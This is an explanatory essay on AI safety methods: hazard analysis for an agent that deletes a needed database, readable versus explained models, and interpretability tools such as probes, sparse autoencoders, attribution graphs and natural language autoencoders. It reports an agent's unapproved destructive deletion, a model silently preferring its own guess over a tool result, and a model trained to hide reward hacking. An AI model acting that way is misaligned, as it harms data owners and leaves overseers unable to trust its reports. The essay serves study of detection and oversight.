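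The agent makes its mistake at the fourth point, when it decides that the database is abandoned. That point ranks lower because two later steps can still prevent the loss. This helps, because people find that point the hardest to read.

The company could also change the process, as Codex Alimentarius advises. Instead of erasing a database, the servers could move it to storage that the agent cannot reach and keep it there for thirteen months, long enough for the accounts department to notice it was gone. A wrong approval would then cause the company some inconvenience. The employee's judgement would no longer be critical for this hazard, and engineers could test the new safeguard directly by restoring a database.

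### A precedent for checking only the critical parts

Software engineers have long reserved their most demanding checks for part of a system. Formal methods describe software mathematically so that engineers can prove it meets its specification, but they take a great deal of time and skill. Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (MIRI, 2013) quotes a 1995 passage in which Jonathan Bowen and Michael Hinchey observe that most successful projects apply formal methods only to critical portions. Even in the well-known CICS project, engineers applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

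A company could prove the agent's permission check correct in this way and leave the language model unproved. John Fox warns elsewhere in the essay that such a proof would cover only what its writers thought to specify. If engineers prove that no "delete" command runs without approval, the agent might still empty a database by overwriting its contents, or change a setting so that the server erases old files automatically. The specification would have to cover every action that destroys data, whatever its name.

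The precedent supports concentrating effort, but CICS was ordinary software that people had written and divided into parts. The critical tenth is much harder to find in a trained network.

### Where the analogy with food breaks down

The steps on a food factory's production line are separate, and cooking happens only in the oven, so staff can draw a diagram of the line and walk along it to check the diagram. A neural network also has layers in a known order, but no layer has the job of deciding whether a database is abandoned. The MIRI essay quotes a 2005 description by Zeshan Kurd of network behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer". Researchers have since developed methods for finding some meaningful signals inside language models, but they still have to search for them.

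The decisive step may also come before the agent writes down its conclusion. When it writes that the database must be an abandoned test copy, the network may already have computed that conclusion. Or the outcome may have been practically certain once the agent searched only the last ninety days. An inspector who reads the written conclusion would then see the result of the decision but miss its cause.

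For some hazards, the origin does not matter. Cooking kills *Salmonella* whether it came from the farm or from a dirty knife. Similarly, a permission check stops an unapproved deletion whatever prompted it. Control at a late step works when the harm can only happen through an action that people can recognise.

A later check does not work when recognising the harm requires the same judgement that is in doubt. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, its software can detect a score below 600 but not whether that score underrates the applicant. A loan officer or an appeal might correct the error, but the officer sees little beyond the score, and many applicants may never appeal. The critical control point is then the model's computation of the score. The bank has no equivalent of the 155°F cooking temperature for that step, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

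Another difference is that bacteria do not respond to the inspector. The second method that Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, and they accept that a strategic agent would violate this assumption. If such an agent knew the safety plan, passing a check would be much weaker evidence that it was safe.

Listing points one by one can also hide weaknesses they share. Suppose the permission check and the employee each miss one dangerous deletion in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent. If they always miss the same deletions, they still miss one in ten, and the second control adds nothing. Carlucci and colleagues describe how shared failures could develop when the same teams set the rules for every control and pressure to work faster loosens all the rules together. An inspector who looked at each control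 separately might find each one only slightly weaker than before.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more broadly to borrowing risk methods from hardware engineering. Methods such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, which examines how each component can fail, assume that parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, which means that the same flaw causes the same failure whenever the conditions recur, and only a design change removes it. For example, an agent that takes ninety days without use as proof of abandonment will misjudge every database that the company opens once a year.

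This objection does not apply to STPA, which neither assumes random failures nor requires failure rates. Khlaaf names STPA among the methods needed to analyse how the parts of a complex system interact. But Khlaaf also identifies two difficulties in applying system safety methods to AI, and STPA does not resolve either of them.

One such point is deciding how much risk to tolerate when a model can fail in new ways that nobody can quantify. Carlucci and colleagues derive constraints that show the problem. Oversight must detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can carry it out, which a company can measure in seconds. Safeguards must also match the model's actual capabilities at all times, which no instrument measures.

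The other difficulty is that a machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers can often work out what the permission check will do from its design. A company can use STPA to establish that the agent must not treat a database as abandoned while a department still needs it, but it cannot tell from the language model's design whether the agent will follow that rule. It has to examine what the trained model learned, or have a component that people can read decide whether a database is abandoned.

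## Should a critical component be built readable or explained afterwards?

If nobody can read a bank's credit model, the bank can replace it with one that people can follow, or keep it and use a separate method to explain each score. The choice matters because a wrong refusal of credit can go unnoticed for years.

### Models that people can read

A rule list is about the simplest readable model. It consists of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years:

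1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old with one prior offence, none of the first three rules applies, so the model predicts no arrest. Anyone can check this in seconds. They can also see that the first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and object to it.

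The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS derived it from data. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most without trying them, and it found the best one for this dataset in under a minute.

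A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Rudin's five-item example predicts arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more past arrests and one for being 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two past arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest.

An additive model is more flexible, because each factor has its own curve. A first missed payment may lower an applicant's score by 25 points and a second by only five more. The model adds up the values from all the curves. Suppose the bank starts everyone at 580, and the man who wants a car loan gains 40 points for a long credit history, loses 25 for a missed payment and loses 24 for his debts. His score is 571, below the threshold of 600. The loan officer can see that removing just one penalty would raise the man's score only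 to 596 or 595, so he would need both removed to reach the threshold.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like these rather than opaque models that are explained later. Many explanation methods fit a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. The imitation cannot match the original everywhere, since otherwise the bank could use it instead. If it agrees with the original on 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the original's output for the other 10%. The bank can find those cases by comparing the two outputs, but it is much harder to notice when the imitation gives the same output as the original for different reasons.

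Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS computed them from other facts. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race itself.

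Rudin's best-known evidence on accuracy also comes from COMPAS. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and the rule list above uses only age, sex and prior offences, yet their error rates are similar on data from Broward County, Florida. A longer form is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

The rule list is good evidence that courts gain little from a long secret questionnaire, but weaker evidence that complex machine learning has nothing to add, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 contest is closer to the bank's situation. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models did just as well as black boxes on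 FICO's data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an additive one.

Rudin also suggests why this might happen often. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. The larger this group of good models, called a Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical data, so a bank cannot use it to tell in advance whether a simple model will be good enough for its own applicants.

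Rudin considers a rule that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model is.

### What readability may cost

Some readable models perform worse than opaque ones. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) discusses the objection that medicine should use an opaque model if it is more accurate, since doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals let only specialists operate x-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. They would use a simple readable model whenever possible and decide case by case how to handle any loss of accuracy.

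To do that, a bank needs to know how much accuracy it would lose. If it scores 10,000 applicants a year and the readable model is right one percentage point less often, it misjudges 100 more people. Reading the model may help the bank find and correct enough other errors to outweigh this. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models exposed problems in the data, and correcting them brought significant improvements. But a bank can't weigh these effects until it has built both models, which is a good reason for Rudin's weaker proposal.

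A more serious limit is that Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data such as debt or age, where each value means something by itself, unlike the value of a single pixel. For photographs, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. It is roughly as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. People can see which parts it compares, but not why it treats two of them as similar.

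### An eye scan in two stages

Developers can also split an opaque system in two and make the output passed between the halves readable. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, did this for three-dimensional scans of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A mapping network labels every point of the scan as one of 15 classes, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A diagnosis network then uses only this map to recommend how urgently to refer the patient. Both networks are opaque, but a clinician can check the map against the scan, for example to see whether there is fluid where the map shows it.

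De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 patients whose later records showed the right referral. It was wrong for 5.5% of them, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight human experts working from the same scans. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent care. The researchers also trained a network to go straight from the scan to the referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%. At least for this task, making the intermediate step readable did not reduce accuracy.

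The map proved useful when the researchers tested the system on scans from another manufacturer's machine and the error rate rose to 46.6%. The mapping network had wrongly labelled unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina. The system runs five separately trained copies of this network, and their maps of these scans differed sharply, so a clinician looking at them could have seen that something was wrong and roughly where. The researchers then retrained only the mapping network, adding 152 hand-labelled scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4% (4 errors in 116 cases).

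However, a correct map does not show how the diagnosis network uses it. To check the network, a clinician would have to make an independent diagnosis from the map and compare it with the network's. Even then, a disagreement would not prove the network wrong, since the eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of cases even with all the information. The study measured the system's accuracy but did not test whether clinicians who see the maps catch more of its mistakes. De Fauw and colleagues caution that the approach may not work directly where the map leaves out information that the diagnosis needs.

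### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck puts named concepts where the eye-scan system has a map. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns the input into a value for each concept on a list, and a classifier head computes the verdict from those values:

input → concepts → verdict.

In a bank, the encoder might read two years of account statements and output 0.9 for "unstable income" and 0.2 for "heavy debts". The head could be a simple weighted sum of these values. If the loan officer knows that the man's income only looks unstable because he changed banks, the officer can set that value to 0 and have the head recompute the score. However, people must label many past cases for every concept, and the list of concepts may leave out something that matters, which lowers accuracy, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic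 Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) observes.

The concept values can also contain information that their names don't mention. Suppose younger applicants default more often, age is not on the list of concepts, and the bank trains the encoder and the head together to predict defaults. The encoder may learn to output 0.91 for "unstable income" for a young applicant and 0.89 for an older one. The officer reads both as "yes", but the head can use the difference, which makes the score depend on age even though every visible concept is about money.

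Researchers call this concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is the value in the model and Y is the outcome. Even accurate concepts can leak, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that the problem is hard to notice because it does not hurt the model's performance.

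One way to test whether a model relies only on its concepts is to make the concepts meaningless. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a frog might carry the labels of a truck, and retrained several models. A model that relies only on its concepts should then do no better than guessing. One design, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate as before because its head predicted the answer from small differences in the concept values, regardless of what the concepts were called.

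*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to round each concept to yes or no before the head uses it. The head then receives the same input for 0.91 and 0.89. A model with rounded concepts stayed at or near chance in the shuffling test.

A low leakage score can mislead. The score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, while another design, ECBM, scored 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. An auditor therefore has to check both that the concepts carry no extra information about the answer and that the answer depends on them.

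The eye-scan system is probably better protected than most bottlenecks. De Fauw and colleagues trained the mapping network to reproduce human labels and did not adjust it to improve the referrals, so training did not reward it for adding extra clues to the map. The map also gives each point a single label, with no decimals that could carry such clues.

### How far readable design has scaled

Language models are a much harder case, since nobody can list in advance everything their weights should do. In the 2025 OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make the weights themselves easier to read by training small language models on Python code and forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few enough connections for researchers to trace.

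The team chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model of similar ability. One circuit closes quotations in Python, which accepts single or double quotation marks but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information from earlier to later positions in a text, then finds the mark and copies its type to the end, where the model writes the matching one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

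Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. To track how deeply lists are nested, the circuit averages a bracket signal over the whole text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close nested lists wrongly, which it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, because it could have failed.

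Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They took about a day to work out each of three circuits by hand, and they do not expect to read the most capable models this way. They suggest training a sparse model to mirror a large one only on a narrow, important matter such as deception, much as engineers concentrate formal proofs on critical code. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of an ordinary model.

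Concept layers have reached larger models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from their company, Guide Labs. Just before it chooses a word, the model divides its internal state into contributions from more than 33,000 labelled concepts, about three times as many unlabelled ones, and a remainder. The score of each possible word is exactly the sum of these:

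word's score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder.

Engineers can strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes. The concept layer makes up about 4% of the parameters. The model scores within roughly 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

By the company's own measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the word scores and the remainder accounts for the rest. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so the share that people can read is smaller. The team kept the remainder because removing it made the model noticeably less capable. Late in the main training run, the labelled and unlabelled parts began to carry overlapping information, which makes it harder to tell what a label covers.

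The concept layer also comes at the very end of the network, so it shows which concepts make a word more likely, but not how the model determined that a concept applied. If an agent deleted a database, an engineer might learn that the concept "database administration" made the word "delete" more likely, which the engineer would already expect. To be useful there, the list would need a concept such as "nobody needs this data", and people would have to label examples of it. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

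### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Many organisations have opaque models that they do not want to replace, so they need a method that explains a finished model. One such method, Shapley attribution, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It adapts the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.10 when it knows nothing about an applicant, 0.30 when it knows only his income, 0.20 when it knows only his debt, and 0.60 when it knows both. Together, the two facts raise the risk by 0.50. How much each one adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

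| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income gets 0.30 and debt 0.20, which add up to 0.50. For a set N of n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion combinations of known and unknown inputs, so SHAP, the best-known software for this, often estimates the shares.

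A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In Rudin's example, a loan applicant learns that he would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by rerunning the model with the lower figure, and the applicant may be able to act on the information.

But several changes may each be enough to reverse a refusal, such as $1,000 less debt, $3,000 more income or another year at the same address. To say which is smallest, someone has to decide how many dollars of debt equal a year at an address. A true counterfactual can also omit what matters. If paying off $1,000 would reverse the refusal, the letter need not mention that the model also lowers the applicant's score because of his postal district.

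### Where explanations of finished models fail

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which destroys the network's ability to classify, and drew the maps again. Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced almost the same map as before. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which are in the image whatever the network has learned. Other methods passed the test, so the results are not a reason to reject all saliency maps.

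Even a map that passes shows only where the relevant pixels are, not how the network uses them. Rudin compares two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Shapley values have a different weakness. They depend on what the model predicts when an input is missing, but most models can't leave an input blank, so the software fills in a substitute, such as another applicant's debt. This may create an implausible applicant, with a monthly income of $1,500 and a mortgage of $900,000. Madsen and colleagues object that a model's output for such a case reflects guesswork beyond its training data, not the input's actual role. A dishonest lender could exploit this with a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives fair results for artificial ones. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that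 attackers can fool SHAP, and repeat the advice to keep unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

Different methods can also disagree about the same decision, even when each is applied correctly. Suppose the bank removes one fact at a time from the full application. Without income, the predicted risk falls from 0.60 to 0.20, so income gets 0.40. Without debt, it falls to 0.30, so debt gets 0.30. Shapley attribution gave income 0.30 and debt 0.20. Each method measures something slightly different, and a bank that has to state its reasons could choose the method whose result it prefers.

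Retraining can change the reasons too. Madsen and colleagues note that two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations for the same input. Rudin's argument about Rashomon sets is that if many good models exist, one of them may be simple. But the reasons that model gives an applicant are then only one set among several that fit the data equally well. A readable model at least shows which reasons the bank actually uses.

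Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorems cover methods, including SHAP, that divide the full difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. When two models are added together, each input's share must also equal the sum of its shares in the two models. For classes of model as rich as ordinary neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a slightly higher income would lower the predicted risk.

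A model with only one input shows how this can happen. Suppose the risk depends only on years at the current address, the average risk is 0.20, and a man who has lived at his address for two years gets 0.30. His Shapley value is the difference, 0.10. At three years the risk might drop to 0.05 or jump to 0.50, but his Shapley value is still 0.10 as long as the average stays the same. To find out what happens at three years, the bank should run the model with that input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test whenever the user has a specific question.

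### Choosing for the loan and the agent

For the loan, the readable model is the better choice unless the bank can show that it is much less accurate. The entries on an application have a clear meaning on their own, and the reasons in a refusal letter could come straight from the points that produced the score. The bank would still have to defend those points, just as a court would have to defend a rule that predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20.

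Explanations of finished models are more useful to developers than to applicants. Rudin describes a network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, a sign of which machine had taken them. Even an imperfect explanation could have drawn attention to that. A developer can then run further tests to check a suspicion, which an applicant who only has a letter explaining the decision cannot do.

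Nobody has yet built a fully readable language model that is capable enough to run a company's servers. But the agent could be limited to proposing deletions, and a short, readable program could allow a database to be deleted only if nobody had opened it for thirteen months, a backup existed and its owner had agreed. Some judgements, such as whether a message is an attempt to deceive someone, can't be reduced to a short program. For those, engineers have to look inside the language model.

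## How are the internals of a language model read?

Engineers who look inside a language model work mainly with its activations. An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that each layer produces for every token (a word or word fragment). Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record these lists. In the deletion case, an engineer could save an activation from just before the agent writes that the database must be an abandoned test copy.

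Researchers call methods that use a model's internal data white-box, and methods that use only inputs and outputs black-box. Recording an activation is easy, but it is hard to find out what it represents and check that the answer is right.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one property that an engineer has chosen in advance. To build one for the deletion case, the engineer might collect activations from 1,000 databases that the model treats as abandoned and 1,000 that it treats as being in use. A simple training procedure then looks for weights that separate the two groups. For an activation with the numbers h₁ to hₙ, the probe computes

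score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and reports "abandoned" if the score exceeds a threshold, here zero. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (1.2, −0.4, 2.0), the weights are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) and b is −1. The score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.8, so the probe reports "abandoned".

A probe's success on its training cases doesn't show that it detects what the engineer intended. If each activation has 5,000 numbers and there are only 2,000 cases, some weighted sum will almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the engineer assigned the labels at random. The engineer therefore has to test the probe on new cases, preferably ones that differ from the training cases in irrelevant ways. For example, if every abandoned database in the training set had "test" in its name, the probe may have learned to detect that word. Testing it on a busy database called "test results" would reveal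 the mistake.

A probe that passes such tests shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a clerk might be able to work out where a loan applicant lives from the phone number in the file, even if the bank's score ignores that number. Probes are still attractive for monitoring because computing one weighted sum per token adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model.

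### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. Unexpected features (properties of the input or of the model's state that its activations represent) are hard to discover by reading one number at a time, because each number in the list usually doesn't stand for a single feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern across the whole list.

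Two numbers can represent three features if each feature has its own direction. Feature A could be the direction (1, 0), B the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and C the direction (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as three arrows on a page can point. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, the network takes a weighted sum of the activation's two numbers, using that feature's direction as the weights, and replaces a negative result with zero.

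| Active features | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature comes back at full strength when it is active alone, at half strength when two are active, and not at all when three are. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This is a reasonable assumption for text, since a passage about Korean history is rarely also about nested brackets or overdue loans.

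A sparse autoencoder uses this assumption to undo the mixing. It is a small network that an engineer trains on many activations from the same layer. It first encodes the activation h as a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative, and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths as ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many strong features. Suppose λ is 0.1. Describing an activation with one feature at strength 2, leaving an error of 0.1, costs 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Five features with a total strength of 4 and no error would cost 0.4, so training favours the single feature.

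The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. A person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "number ending in 92". The engineer can then check whether the label predicts where the feature is active in new text. The labels can still be wrong even when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well. No reconstruction is perfect, so part of every activation stays unexplained.

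### Attribution graphs

A list of features at one layer does not show how the model got from the prompt to its answer. Those steps are hard to trace because they pass through the model's neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains that a readable feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, such as setting negative totals to zero. Following all of them produces circuits too large to read. A transcoder avoids this by imitating what a block of neurons does to its input with features, only a few of which are active at once. Engineers can then trace connections between features without going through every neuron.

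An attribution graph maps such connections for one prompt and one answer. Its nodes are features at particular tokens, and its arrows show estimates of how strongly one feature affected another feature or the final output. A common estimate multiplies a feature's strength by the rate at which the output would change if that strength rose slightly. If a feature has strength 3 and each extra unit raises the score of the answer "491" by 0.5, the arrow's value is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

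Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a graph of this kind to examine a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model replied 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question. A feature for numbers ending in 92 appeared at the tool's output but had less influence on the reply. The model had worked out an answer in advance and favoured it over the tool's result.

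The same fault would matter more in an agent that queries a server about recent activity and then reports its own earlier guess. The arrows in a graph are estimates of the effects of small changes, and a large change may have a different effect, so an engineer would have to suppress the "91" feature and see whether the reply changes to confirm the account.

### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids the labelling step. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduce it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes one activation and returns a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. These are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

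To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change to an activation at a given layer would alter the activations at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. They average the results over 1,000 passages to get a single table of numbers, J, for that layer. To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the table the model itself uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token. The function "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Averaging matters because an activation may favour a word in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage. Suppose a change raises the score of "abandoned" by 0.4 in one passage and lowers it by 0.4 in another. The average is zero, and the lens does not associate that change with the word.

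Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model only counted. As the count progressed, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other examples, the top words showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or had identified web search results as an attempt to plant instructions.

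The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they reflect the next word instead. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which may include "abandoned" but not "the accounts department opens this once a year".

A word's absence from the list also doesn't mean that the information is absent from the model. Anthropic found that when researchers blocked the representations the lens detects, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but could no longer do more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, describes an experiment in which blocking the representation of "Spanish" disrupted the model's ability to report the language or reason about it, but the model still handled Spanish text automatically. An agent could therefore act automatically on information that the lens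 doesn't detect.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe activations in whole paragraphs. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it, which the researchers call an explanation. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and computes an activation from them.

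The researchers train both models to make the rebuilt activation ĥ resemble the original h, by minimising the average of

‖h − ĥ‖².

If the original activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the rebuilt version is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The reconstructor receives only the text that the verbalizer writes. If an activation represents the user as a Russian speaker and the text leaves this out, the reconstructor cannot restore it, and the error grows.

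The reconstructor learns as in ordinary training, by adjusting its weights directly to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It tries out explanations, and training makes those that led to smaller errors more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier writing style.

Copies of an ordinary model produce nonsense when they first receive an activation as input, so the researchers began with warm-up training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained both halves of the NLA on pairs of these descriptions and the matching activations. This gave the explanations their readable style, but it also built in another model's guesses about what activations contain. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

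They report success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average error ÷ average error when guessing the mean activation).

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.40 and the NLA's error is 0.08, the FVE is 0.8. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

### Why a good reconstruction may still come with a false description

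The reconstruction error measures whether the text is useful to the reconstructor, not whether it is true. The two models might develop a private code, for example by using "rabbit" to stand for something unrelated to rabbits. In some early runs without the warm-up, the explanations did become garbled while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should have disrupted a code that depended on particular words or their order, but the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the text carried most of the information.

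The verbalizer might also score well by copying the passage the model just read, which would tell an engineer nothing new. It cannot copy the whole passage, because explanations are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the passages in training were longer, but the explanations do sometimes quote parts of it.

A harder problem is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, can add its own inferences to its description of an activation. Given an activation that represents a chemistry question, it might write that the passage is an exam, even if the model under study never made that inference. A probe is much less able to add information in this way because it only computes a weighted sum.

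Explanations can also contain plainly false statements. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in its description of a poem's prompt, but the phrase was not there. Another referred to a specific chronicle of the Korean Joseon dynasty, when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer.

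The researchers looked for ways to tell true statements from false ones:

- Statements about the general theme of a text were right more often than statements about names or quotations.
- Statements that recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, on average, but the difference was too noisy to settle whether any single statement was true.

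All three findings come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check against that text. Statements about the model's reasoning might be wrong more or less often, and there is no text to check them against.

The researchers also tested five kinds of case where they could predict what an activation should contain. Explanations became more informative over training for all three Claude models studied, though some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the models make that comparison unreliable, but it is still a reason not to treat reconstruction as a measure of insight. A language model that only read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests don't show that an NLA can find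 something hidden.

A test with a hidden target comes closer to that. The team applied NLAs to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it did so. The hidden motive appeared in the explanations, and an automated auditor that used the explanations identified the motive more often than auditors without them, though only in a minority of attempts. The motive appeared when the NLA was applied just before the middle of the network, but two-thirds of the way through, the explanations included only particular habits that followed from it.

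The compute an NLA needs limits where it can be used. Its verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. A company could run a probe, which needs little compute, on everything its agent does and use an NLA only on the tokens just before a command to delete something.

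### From correlation to cause

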